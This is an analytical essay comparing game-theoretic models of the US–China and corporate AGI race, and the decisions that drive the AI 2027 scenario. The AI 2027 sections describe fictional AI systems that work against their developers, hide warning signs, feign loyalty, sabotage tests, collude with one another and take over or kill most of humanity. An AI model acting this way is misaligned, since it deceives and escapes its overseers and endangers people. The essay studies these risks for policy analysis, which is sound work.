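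Repetition offers less hope for cooperation in a later RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026). The paper models a contest in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when the model includes growing risks such as misuse and misaligned AI.

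### How a shared disaster drops out

*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) starts from a puzzle. In standard investment theory, great uncertainty is a reason to wait, because a firm that waits can avoid an expensive mistake. Yet the United States and China are speeding up work on a technology that both acknowledge could end in catastrophe.

In the model, two states each decide when to deploy AGI. The system is worth V, costs I to deploy, and works safely with probability π, which rises with the time spent on safety research. If it fails, each state loses D. In the simplest version, the winner takes everything, so the state that comes second gets nothing if the system is safe and loses D if it isn't. The expected payoffs are

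- πV − (1 − π)D − I for the state that deploys first, and
- −(1 − π)D for the state that comes second.

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares them. The difference is πV − I, and the state prefers to go first whenever that is positive.

Suppose that V is 40, I is 10, D is 200 and there is an 80 per cent chance that the system is safe. Going first is worth 32 − 40 − 10 = −18, and coming second is worth −40. Each state would rather deploy than let the other do so, even though it expects a net loss from deploying. If the disaster were ten times as bad, going first would be worth −378 and coming second −400, so going first would still be better by 22.

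With these numbers, a state wants to deploy first once V passes 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only when V is above 62.5. Tan calls the range in between the suicide region. Raising D from 200 to 2,000 moves the upper end from 62.5 to 512.5 but leaves the lower end at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without making any state wait.

Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account, because a state that doesn't strike first can expect to avoid the war, so the prospect of destruction gives it a reason not to strike. Tan also doubts that a limited AI disaster would by itself slow the race. It might persuade both governments that D is larger than they thought, but D doesn't affect when they deploy.

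### The assumption behind the result

All of this assumes that if one state waits, the other will deploy an equally dangerous system. This assumption is also why c makes no difference in the RAND model when the rival is certain to race. Tan's states compare going first with coming second. The comparison leaves out the outcome in which neither deploys, much as the British railway memorandum of 1903 did.

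Putting that outcome back changes the result, because each state gets 0 if neither deploys, which is better than the −18 from deploying. Let p be the probability that the rival will hold back for good if this state does. Waiting is then worth −40(1 − p), which is better than deploying when p is above 55 per cent, so the example is now a trust dilemma. The size of the disaster also matters again, because with D at 2,000 a state needs to be only 5.5 per cent sure that its rival will hold back for good. Tan dismisses voluntary pauses because they leave the payoffs unchanged, so the difficult part of a promise to hold back is keeping it for good.

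The danger also affects the states' decisions again if they think one system is safer than the other, but this can make matters worse. A state that rates its own system at 80 per cent and its rival's at 78 will want to deploy once V reaches 7.5 instead of 12.5, because it thinks it is protecting everyone from the rival's carelessness. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium. It grows with D, so the people who most fear a disaster may be in the greatest hurry, and both sides can have this motive at once. If the state instead rated its rival's system at 90 per cent, it would wait until V reached 37.5. An inspection that showed the rival to be just as careful would remove one reason to rush, but the threshold would only return to 12.5.

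### Why an honest rival is not enough

In RAND's prisoner's dilemma, a country gains by racing even when it has proof that its rival will hold back, because it gets 74 by racing alone and 60 if both hold back. To deter it, a penalty for racing would have to be larger than 14, or larger than 28 if inspectors caught only half of all breaches. An enforceable agreement would give each country 60 instead of the 50 it gets when both race.

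Governments could also change the payoffs. If coming second were worth 70 instead of 20, the gain from racing would fall from 24 to 9, just below the cost of 10. Finding ways to be careful without losing much time would have a similar effect, since raising x from 0.2 to 0.4 cuts the gain to 8. Either change would turn the race into a trust dilemma. But a country would still need evidence good enough to make it 90 per cent sure that its rival would also be careful in the first case, and 80 per cent sure in the second.

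Tan's remedies also change the payoffs. In the example with D at 200, giving the loser 44 per cent of the prize would raise the deployment threshold from 12.5 to 112.5, the point at which the two states together can expect to gain. A large deposit that a state loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate could do the same. Tan sets the deposit at 2D, or 400 here, assuming that the state loses it only if the system fails. If the state lost it for any uncertified deployment, as Tan also proposes, 80 would be enough. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit of twice the cost of global ruin, and thinks deposits would work best against disasters that people survive.

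Verification has a narrower role in Tan's model. If monitoring shows that the rival will be technically unable to deploy for a long time, the leader can stop worrying about being overtaken and put safety first. Evidence of what a rival can do lasts longer than evidence of what it intends. But monitoring can backfire late in the race, when a laggard that sees its rival about to succeed may rush to deploy an unsafe system. Tan therefore recommends combining verification with a shared prize.

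Companies can get into the same position as Tan's states. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms above a critical market size will race even though they can expect to be worse off if they achieve AGI. The model's remedies, which again act on incentives, include consolidating the industry, regulating the resources firms use, and finding ways to bind firms to their commitments.

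### Is the prize that large and the danger that small?

The obvious objection to RAND's model is that racing is the dominant choice only if winning is worth much more than coming second and the added danger is modest. In *Against Racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) accept that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma for someone who believes in racing, but reject the beliefs behind those payoffs. They doubt that the winner could completely dominate the losers and argue that racing increases the risks. Katzke and Futerman likewise dispute the payoffs, and argue for ones that produce a trust dilemma.

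Even a small risk of disaster can break the condition. Tan cites a survey in which the median AI researcher put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 5 per cent. If racing added that much risk, and a government thought such an outcome more than ten times as bad as winning would be good, c would be more than half of A. Racing would then no longer be the dominant choice, however large the prize. But the survey doesn't show how much of the risk comes from racing, and a government that puts the added risk at 0.5 per cent could still be in a prisoner's dilemma.

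Another doubtful assumption is that both countries bear the full cost c even if the careful one wins. In a model closer to the one in "Racing to the Precipice", the danger would arise only if a country that raced came first. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, a country facing a rival that was certain to race would then do better to restrain, provided c was above 120. Its one-in-five chance of coming first with a safe system would be worth more than better odds in a reckless race.

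Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, which cannot happen in a model where both sides choose simultaneously. In the example with c at 10, suppose the rival would restrain with 90 per cent probability if it saw restraint and 10 per cent if it saw racing. Restraint would then be worth 56.6 and racing 52.4. Racing's dominance depends on the assumption that neither side's choice affects the other's, which is reasonable if neither can see the other and much less so if both can.

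Abraham and colleagues can answer much of this, because they never claim that the condition must hold. They describe the model as neutral and list changes that could alter the result, including a possible advantage to coming second, unequal payoffs and extra danger when both countries race. If both governments believed that the danger outweighed the gain, incentives in the model would favour cooperation. But they expect incentives to favour acceleration until the two countries have ways to coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

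Tan defends the large prize more directly, arguing that an AGI could improve itself if it did research faster than people, so the winner's lead would keep growing and a rival would have little chance of catching up. Tan also uses the model to explain why the United States and China are accelerating now. Their acceleration is weak evidence for these payoffs, since distrust or a belief that the danger was small could produce the same race.

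## "The Manhattan Trap": the case that states would race only out of distrust

*The Manhattan Trap* argues that a state would race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks, only because it feared that another state would. Katzke and Futerman reason that if superintelligence were powerful enough to be worth racing for, winning would be so dangerous that every state would prefer nobody to race. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma that Abraham and colleagues describe, in which a country gains by racing even against a rival it knows to be holding back.

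### Two assumptions from the people who want to race

For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of writers who want the United States to build artificial superintelligence first, such as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. They then ask what follows.

The first premise is that superintelligence gives whoever builds it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one, and the new capability must also defeat nuclear deterrence. Someone who expects AI to spread slowly through the economy, as industrial machinery did, can reject this premise, but doing so removes the main reason to race.

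The second premise is that states understand all this, act rationally, and put their own survival first. Advocates of racing usually say that the United States must win to protect itself, not to conquer anyone.

### Three ways to lose by winning

The first danger is war. A nuclear power would see a rival's project as a threat to its existence, since a finished superintelligence could take away its ability to retaliate. It might therefore attack data centres and chip factories before the rival succeeds, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the runners-up regularly came into direct military conflict.

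"The Manhattan Trap" considers three ways the United States might escape this danger and casts doubt on all of them. If its rivals hadn't noticed what superintelligence could do, there would be no race to win. If it tried to hide the project, the project would probably be too big to hide. If its rivals chose not to attack because they expected to win, the race would be so close that nobody had time for safety. Spying adds to the problem, because rivals who can steal the work will keep up, and rivals who can't will have more reason to attack.

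The second danger is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general, but argue that it is more likely if the leap is sudden. Control methods that worked on weaker systems might fail, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

The third risk is that superintelligence would concentrate power at home. The company, project leader or security agency in charge of it would have the same advantage over fellow citizens that the state would have over other states, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also push the work into secrecy, so voters would have no say in it.

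A state has to get past all three dangers to benefit from winning. If it had an 80 per cent chance of getting past each, and the chances were independent, it would have only a 51 per cent chance of getting past all three.

### How much distrust it takes to start a race

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the resulting trust dilemma with these payoffs:

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
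| **State restrains** | 10 | 0 |
| **State races** | 2 | 1 |

(The paper's table fits its text only if each cell gives the column player's payoff first.) Under the formula for trust given earlier, the threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or about 11 per cent. A state would race only if it thought its rival was less likely than that to hold back. Katzke and Futerman don't calculate this figure, but they conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

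Another example in the same paper implies a much stricter standard. In the example, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and is 90 per cent sure that it can control the system. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control of its own. The United States therefore builds, accepting a 10 per cent risk to avoid a 20 per cent one. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

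Racing alone is worth 2 out of 10 in the table but the equivalent of 9 in the American example, which counts only the risk of losing control. If the risks of war and a domestic seizure of power lowered the chance of a good outcome to 51 per cent, the United States would need to be only 51 per cent sure that China would not race. So the more pessimistic states are about winning, the less reliable their inspections need to be.

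### Why verification could be enough

In a trust dilemma, a state has no reason to cheat a rival it trusts to comply. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an agreement is unlikely to need penalties, and they reject the view that a ban would have to rest on threats to bomb illegal data centres. They expect verification to establish some trust, which would grow as each side saw the other keep to the agreement. They also think a superintelligence project would be easier to police than AI in general, because it would need enormous data centres and would not yet be part of the civilian economy. They consider a lack of political will a bigger obstacle than technical difficulty.

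Aschenbrenner disagrees, in a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. He calls any arms control agreement extremely unstable when the race is tight, because states could break out too easily and being months behind might mean being behind forever. Katzke and Futerman can reply that nobody would want to break out. But the sudden leap they assume makes it very dangerous to be wrong about that, since inspectors who discovered a breach after the leap would be too late.

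### Would a state really expect to lose by winning?

The argument depends on a state preferring mutual restraint to racing alone. The assumption about survival nearly guarantees this, because a state that cares only about surviving gains nothing from dominating others, so any extra risk makes winning worse than having no race. If its leaders also value wealth, glory or the spread of their political system, the danger of racing has to be large enough to outweigh those gains.

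In the LessWrong post's model, states race only out of distrust if the chance of losing control, q, is large enough. If nobody builds superintelligence, each side gets 0. A side that wins with a safe system gets W, and its rival gets −W. If control is lost, each side gets −D. Racing alone is therefore worth (1 − q)W − qD. This is positive when q is below W / (W + D), and the game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would race even if it trusted the other not to.

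Above that point the game is a trust dilemma, but a state will still race unless it trusts its rival enough. In this model the required trust is (1 − q)W / (qD), which gives the following figures.

| How bad disaster is | Prisoner's dilemma if risk is below | Trust needed at 5% risk | At 12% risk | At 60% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as winning is good | 50% | No amount is enough | No amount is enough | 67% |
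| 9 times as bad | 10% | No amount is enough | 81% | 7% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 19% | 7% | 1% |

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a leader who puts the risk of disaster at 5 per cent would race even with proof that the rival had stopped. A leader who puts it at 12 per cent would stop, given fairly good evidence that the rival had stopped too.

The post replied to Hunter Ash, who had argued on social media that nuclear deterrence has no equivalent here. A country can build nuclear weapons without firing them, but building a superintelligence is the same act as "firing" it. A country that held back would have nothing to retaliate with, so Ash thought restraint made sense only if the chance of disaster was well above 50 per cent. According to the table, Ash's claim is right only if disaster is no worse than winning is good. A state's fear of losing doesn't affect which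 game it is in, but more fear raises the trust it needs.

A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* pointed out that some decision makers may value winning very highly because they hope superintelligence will save them from dying of old age. If winning were twice as good as disaster was bad, the race would be a prisoner's dilemma at any risk of disaster below 67 per cent. The post's author noted that restraint might instead be the best choice, whatever the rival did, if the loser's system could also cause a disaster.

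### A pause that serves each state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from May 2026, addresses the same question for states of unequal strength. Two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.

Each state either races, with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system completely safe. One state eventually wins in every case, so a mutual pause here is closer to a slow, careful race than to a permanent ban. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state, where W now stands for the winner's advantage.

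If the states are evenly matched, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and luck plays a small part, a state that races against a pausing rival has an 82 per cent chance of winning. The paper's formulas give two thresholds for C in this case, and the table compares them with the thresholds for two milder races.

| Evenly matched states | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause whatever the rival does |
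|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little luck | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner's advantage 30% smaller, little luck | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Winner takes everything, twice as much luck | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state would pause if it were sure enough that its rival would too. A state that thinks a catastrophe is twice as bad has to be 79 per cent sure, while one that thinks it is five times as bad has to be only 20 per cent sure. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause even if the other raced.

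Unequal states can disagree about whether to pause even if they agree about the danger. Suppose the leader would win 88 per cent of the time if both sides made the same choice, and C is 2. The leader does best by pausing, whatever the laggard does. But if the leader pauses, racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent, so the laggard would race even with proof that the leader had paused. It would match the leader's pause only if it put C above about 3.6.

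The assumption that a pause removes all the danger is optimistic. If a careful project could still go wrong, a state would gain less by pausing, and C would have to be higher to justify a pause.

### When firms slow down for profit

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask whether companies that care only about money could slow AI development without a government forcing them to. They wrote the paper after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development so that safety research could catch up.

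Two firms choose how fast to advance and can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances steadily, at some fraction of the firms' top speed. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both firms' profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits, and its rival's progress lowers them by less.

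The results below are for a case in which a year of progress at top speed raises a firm's profits by about 20 per cent, a year of its rival's progress lowers them by about 10 per cent, and safety research moves at half that top speed. The risk is constant whenever the firms are ahead of safety research.

- Below a risk of 5 per cent a year, the firms race. Both earn more by racing together than by slowing down together, because profits grow about 5 points faster. Other people might want them to slow down, but the firms themselves are not in a dilemma.
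- Between 5 and 10 per cent, either outcome can last. Both firms would be better off keeping pace with safety research, but neither gains by slowing down if it expects the other to race regardless.
- Above 10 per cent, endless racing is no longer stable, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even against a firm that never did. Keeping pace with safety research remains stable.

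Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If that research moved at 90 per cent of top speed, the two cutoffs would fall to 1 and 2 per cent a year. Faster-growing profits make restraint harder: if profits responded ten times as strongly to progress, the cutoffs would be ten times as high, so firms in a booming market could have a selfish reason to race despite enormous risks.

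Between the two cutoffs, a firm that can hide its progress is tempted to cheat, because it can build a lead before its rival responds. If the firms discount future profits by 15 per cent a year and the risk is 5.5 per cent, restraint can last only if progress stays hidden for no more than about a year. At a risk of 7 per cent, the limit rises to almost five years. If progress stays hidden for longer than that, both firms would prefer mutual restraint but could not sustain it. Fudenberg and Koh therefore see a benefit in letting outside evaluators track what firms have built but not yet released. They model firms, but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

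### What leaders would have to believe

The strongest reply to the trust-dilemma view accepts most of its logic. *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025), a post on a personal blog, points out that overfishing visibly shrinks the catch, so fishing fleets eventually learn that restraint pays. Leaders in an AI race get no such warning, because the prize doesn't shrink and the danger is hard to see from outside. The race therefore remains a prisoner's dilemma as long as leaders believe they can race and win, even if they are wrong. The post grants that convincing demonstrations of AI systems escaping their operators' control could change their minds.

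Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, warns that the existence of a race doesn't show that the prize is worth having. Several cities might hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, even if the horses contain no treasure. In Grace's view, leaders cannot justify the risks they impose on others by pointing to the race, or assume that their rivals could never be persuaded to stop.

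*The Manhattan Trap* describes the real race only if leaders put their state's survival above anything they could gain by winning, and see a real chance that even the winner would suffer a war, lose control of its system, or lose its political order. Losing the political order may not deter people who expect to be in charge afterward. In the examples above, the May model supports a mutual pause between equals only if leaders think a catastrophe would be at least 0.8 to 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. The threshold depends on how much the winner gains and how much luck matters. For the September model, it is enough that firms expect a disaster to end their own profits and that the yearly risk is high compared with what they gain by going faster.

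The evidence about what leaders believe is mostly indirect. According to *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent or more, while Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have said only that it isn't zero. The post also reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a recent speech. But in the post's model, a 10 per cent risk produces a trust dilemma only if disaster is more than nine times as bad as winning is good, and none of the leaders compared the two in these statements.

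Governments' actions are also ambiguous. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* argues that perceptions of the danger are rising, citing an American executive order on AI safety in 2023, the international declaration signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the new government institutes for AI safety. A government that thought the risk was real but small could have done all this and still wanted to win the race. Katzke and Futerman note that in 2024 a commission advising the US Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build human-level AI first, though they add that the idea had not yet influenced policy much.

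Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon said they supported Amodei's call to slow down. People lose nothing by making statements like these, so the statements don't show which game the speakers think they are in.

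## AI 2027: why the fictional developers keep going in the race ending

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional month-by-month account of how an American company might build superintelligence by the end of 2027 while racing a Chinese rival. Unlike the models, it shows a small group of people deciding whether to stop when the evidence of danger is incomplete and the rival is close behind.

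AI 2027 splits into two endings when a committee votes on whether to keep using an AI system that the company's safety researchers distrust. In the race ending, the committee votes to keep using it, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes against it, and people stay in control.

In the race ending of AI 2027, American leaders keep going mostly because they are ahead, the evidence against their AI is inconclusive, and they expect to win. Distrust of China plays a smaller part. In the slowdown ending, by contrast, the two governments fail to reach an agreement partly because neither believes the other can be held to it.

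### Who wrote it, and what for

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen worked on the scenario full time at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo founded after he left OpenAI in 2024. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. Kokotajlo had published a similar forecast in 2021, covering the years up to 2026. Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the date on that earlier forecast could take it for a garbled but reasonable history of those years.

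Lifland explained the purpose of the scenario in AXRP's *50* (2026), an episode of a podcast on AI safety. He thought that people often said AI might take over without working out what that would look like, and that a concrete story gives readers something definite to disagree with. On the largest questions, including misalignment and the role of governments, the team tried to write what it considered most likely. It then added details that it knew were individually improbable.

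AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Its authors wrote the race ending first, repeatedly asking what would happen next. They later added the slowdown ending to show a more hopeful outcome from the same starting point. They think slowing down is the better choice at the vote, but they don't recommend either ending as a plan.

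The scenario is therefore good evidence of what one group of forecasters found plausible, but only weak evidence of what real governments would do.

### How the lead shrinks to two months

The leading American company in the story is OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival is DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI systems to help build the next one. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind, partly because American export controls have left China with only 12 per cent of the world's AI compute.

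In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the weights of Agent-2, OpenBrain's newest system. Weights are the numbers that a system learns in training, and anyone who has them can run a copy. The United States responds with cyberattacks, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. By August DeepCent is only two months behind OpenBrain.

As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a shorter lead leaves the leader less room for caution. But two months also matter far more in this story than they would today. By September, OpenBrain's AI systems are improving its methods about 50 times as fast as human researchers could, so if the company stopped for two months, it would give up more than eight years of progress at the human pace.

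### August 2027: a bigger lead looks better than a treaty

In August, American officials start to worry that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, and diplomats consider what an arms control treaty might look like. They note that large data centres are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offer a starting point, but they don't know how to monitor or enforce a deal.

Most of the government prefers to extend the American lead. It tightens export controls and draws up a plan to give OpenBrain the data centres of other American companies. It also asks the Pentagon to plan for attacks on Chinese data centres as a last resort.

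China has more reason than the United States to want a treaty. It has 10 per cent of the world's compute, while American companies together have 70 per cent, including OpenBrain's 20 per cent. China's DeepCent is also advancing at half OpenBrain's pace. Chinese officials approach American diplomats about arms control, without success.

A month earlier, OpenBrain's American competitors had asked for regulation to slow it down and also failed, because OpenBrain had the President's support. Both requests came from the side that was behind. This makes them easy to dismiss, since a laggard would want the leader to stop whether or not it feared AI. The Chinese overtures are therefore a poor signal of good intentions, even if they are sincere.

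### September and October: the request for a halt

In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that the company's newest system, Agent-4, is working against it. The team asks the company to stop using Agent-4 until they have done more tests. They want to go back to the previous system and use it to design a more transparent successor, even if a less capable one.

The company's leaders take the request seriously. But the evidence is circumstantial, DeepCent is two months behind, and they fear that stopping while DeepCent continues would give China the lead and control over the future.

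In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them. The American government, alarmed by the AI and by OpenBrain's growing power, sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company executives to run the project.

Researchers who want to stop tell the committee that there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents say that nobody has proved Agent-4 is misaligned, and that slowing down would sacrifice the American lead. The only ways to slow down without losing the lead would be to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or to negotiate a last-minute treaty. The people in the room consider both options extreme and unlikely.

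OpenBrain's chief executive proposes a compromise in which Agent-4 gets extra safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at nearly full speed. The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. The company makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear, but the underlying problem remains.

The committee gives oddly little thought to a treaty. China had raised the subject privately in August and was now publicly calling for a pause. Some members may have doubted that China would keep its word, but Kokotajlo and colleagues don't describe anyone trying to find out.

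### November: "Why stop when we are winning?"

By November OpenBrain has a still more capable system, Agent-5, and DeepCent is three months behind. China's leader is now desperate for both countries to agree to slow down. He realises that the United States may soon be able to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have convinced him that misaligned AI is a real danger. He offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause development, and most Americans want their government to negotiate.

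OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" He agrees, and the race continues. Nobody in this scene asks whether China would cheat.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* gives an example of unequal states in which the leader wants to pause and the laggard races to improve its odds. In AI 2027, the roles are reversed. DeepCent, the laggard, has little to gain from continuing because it has fewer chips, weaker AI systems and a rival that won't pause.

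### The deal of 2029

Over the next year both countries put their AI systems in charge of building new weapons, each because its AI warns that the other country is doing the same. In 2029 they agree to stop and to replace both AI systems with a new one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both countries to flourish. The American and Chinese systems together design Consensus-1 and the chips it runs on, and international monitors watch each country make the switch.

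But both of the old systems are misaligned, and Consensus-1 is a compromise between their aims. In mid-2030 it kills most of humanity with biological weapons.

Even perfect monitoring would make no difference in this story. Monitors can confirm that each country has installed the agreed system, but neither government understands what that system is trying to do. The inspections discussed so far let one side check on the other, but here each side also needs to check its own AI.

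### The slowdown ending: caution at home, fear abroad

In the other ending, only two committee members vote differently, and the committee decides 6–4 to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fears about misalignment. The researchers have the same evidence as in the race ending, and DeepCent is just as close.

OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers, who soon find enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The company replaces it with Safer-1, whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4, so OpenBrain loses its lead, and by December its rival has equally capable systems.

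To make up for this, the President uses emergency powers over industry to close the projects of five other American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's compute rises from 20 to 50 per cent, which is five times DeepCent's share.

The clearest security dilemma in the scenario arises when the United States takes over the extra compute so that it can proceed more carefully, but China sees this as preparation for a lead nobody could overcome. China asks for a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one.

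Diplomats discuss five options: doing nothing, going to war, stopping AI development, merging the two projects, or setting up an international body to monitor both. Each country has already worked on the technology to enforce an agreement, and an appendix to AI 2027 describes ways to verify one. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that technical checks can guarantee the other's honesty, though their engineers are more hopeful. They do nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls again.

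DeepCent then cuts corners on safety. It knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own system has the same fault, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. The Chinese government therefore picks a safety method that seems to offer quick results with little loss of performance, and persuades itself that the method will work, but the method fails.

American leaders aren't driven only by fear in this ending either. In February 2028, their AI gives the President three strategies: hold back and let China overtake, race hard for a decisive victory, or make a deal. He chooses to race. In April, some safety researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligent system at OpenBrain, but OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is so close. Safer-4 turns out to be safe, but nobody could have been sure of that beforehand.

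Lifland told AXRP that the team had tried to write an ending in which people kept control even if making AI safe took longer than two or three months. They struggled to find one that seemed realistic, because it was so hard to imagine the two countries giving each other enough time.

### June 2028: a true warning that looks like a trick

By June 2028, Safer-4 strongly suspects that DeepCent-2, the newest Chinese system, is only pretending to be loyal. American diplomats tell their Chinese counterparts that the system is probably misaligned, and offer to prove it if China lets them examine its weights. Chinese leaders suspect a trick and refuse.

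The Americans then offer a series of tests that China could run in its own data centres. China has older AI systems build and run them, and the results indicate that DeepCent-2 is aligned. The Americans reply that DeepCent-2 may have sabotaged the tests, since it has long run security at those data centres, and the talks go no further.

The United States' warning that DeepCent-2 was misaligned was true, but a dishonest rival would have said the same thing. If China gave up its best AI system or handed over the weights, the United States would gain even if the warning was false. The second offer was more credible because China could run the tests itself without giving anything away. But it depended on China being able to rely on its own computers, which it could no longer do.

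The deadlock ends in July, when the two AI systems negotiate directly. Their public treaty resembles the one in the race ending. Both countries gradually replace their chips with ones that can run only a jointly designed AI, and they do so at the same rate so that neither can gain an advantage by backing out halfway. This time one negotiator is aligned with its human masters, and the treaty prevents a war.

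The American warning is honest, but China's leaders still have reason to be suspicious. DeepCent-2 has secretly agreed to let the United States overthrow them, and in 2030, during the peace that follows, the AI systems help protesters do so in a bloodless coup.

### What proof of China's honesty would have changed

If inspectors could have proved in December 2027 that both sides would comply with an agreement, only one of the two stated obstacles would have remained. That obstacle, political pride, might have blocked a deal by itself. In October, a reliable treaty would have given the committee an alternative to stopping alone, so doubts about enforcement may have affected the vote even though no one dwelt on them.

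The refusal in November has a different cause. The President valued winning more than a mutual pause, so he could have been certain of China's good faith and still said no. In the terms used earlier, racing alone (T) was worth more to him than mutual restraint (R), so the United States had the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. China expected to lose and would have been happy to stop.

But the President was wrong about those payoffs. OpenBrain's AI was already misaligned, so winning the race meant losing control of the AI. If he had known that, he would have had strong reason to accept the Chinese offer. He lacked information about his own country's AI, which inspectors in China could not have supplied.

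### The October vote as a calculation

Kokotajlo and colleagues don't put numbers on the committee's choice. The following illustration shows how its members might have reasoned, using invented figures.

Suppose that a safe American victory is worth 1 and an AI takeover is worth 0, whichever country's AI is responsible. Three other quantities matter:

- q is the risk of a takeover from either country's AI if its developer doesn't pause.
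- k is the chance that the United States keeps its lead after a pause that makes its own AI safe.
- v is the value to the committee of a safe Chinese victory. In terms of enmity, it is 1 − e.

If the United States continues, assume that it is certain to stay ahead. Continuing is then worth 1 − q. If it pauses, it wins safely with probability k. Otherwise China wins, and its AI is safe with probability 1 − q. The committee should continue if

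1 − q > k + (1 − k)(1 − q)v.

Solving for q gives the highest risk at which continuing is still the better choice:

q* = 1 − k / (1 − (1 − k)v).

| Chance of keeping the lead after a pause (k) | Highest acceptable risk if a safe Chinese win is worth 0.3 | Highest acceptable risk if it is worth 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 86% | 47% |
| 30% | 62% | 19% |
| 60% | 32% | 6% |
| 90% | 7% | 1% |

If the chance of keeping the lead is 30 per cent, a committee that would hate a Chinese victory (v = 0.3) continues until the risk of takeover passes about 62 per cent. A committee that would hardly mind a Chinese victory (v = 0.9) stops at about 19 per cent. Two members could therefore agree that the risk was 50 per cent and still vote differently. Continuing would be worth 0.5 to both, but pausing would be worth 0.41 to a member with v = 0.3 and 0.62 to a member with v = 0.9.

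The committee could also have made a pause less damaging. The government had been planning since August to give OpenBrain other companies' compute. If that had doubled k to 60 per cent, even the more hostile committee would have stopped once the risk passed 32 per cent. In the slowdown ending the government does transfer the compute, but only after the vote.

Better information about China's AI could also change the committee's decision. If the committee knew that DeepCent's system was safe, the thresholds for k = 30 per cent would fall from 62 to 49 per cent and from 19 to 7 per cent. If the committee were sure that DeepCent's system would take over, both thresholds would rise to 70 per cent, because stopping would then help only if the United States kept its lead.

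The same arithmetic can explain why a treaty might have succeeded in October and failed in November. Suppose a reliable treaty would let both countries make their AI safe and leave the United States with a 90 per cent chance of keeping its lead. With v at 0.3, the treaty would be worth 0.93. If the committee put the risk at 30 per cent in October, continuing would be worth 0.70 and pausing alone 0.45. The committee would continue rather than pause alone, but it would sign the treaty if it could. By November the warning signs have gone. If American leaders now put the risk at 5 per cent, continuing is worth 0.95, which is more than the treaty's 0.93, so they turn the treaty down even if they are sure China would honour it.

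This also shows why the chief executive's compromise was tempting. The quick fixes did not reduce the risk, but they lowered the committee's estimate of it, so the compromise appeared to work without giving up any of the lead.

### Is the lead worth protecting?

The story depends on a lead of two or three months being enormously valuable. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes this idea in real AI policy debates. He argues that AI capabilities spread too quickly for any country to gain a lasting lead by dropping safety rules, and notes that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months.

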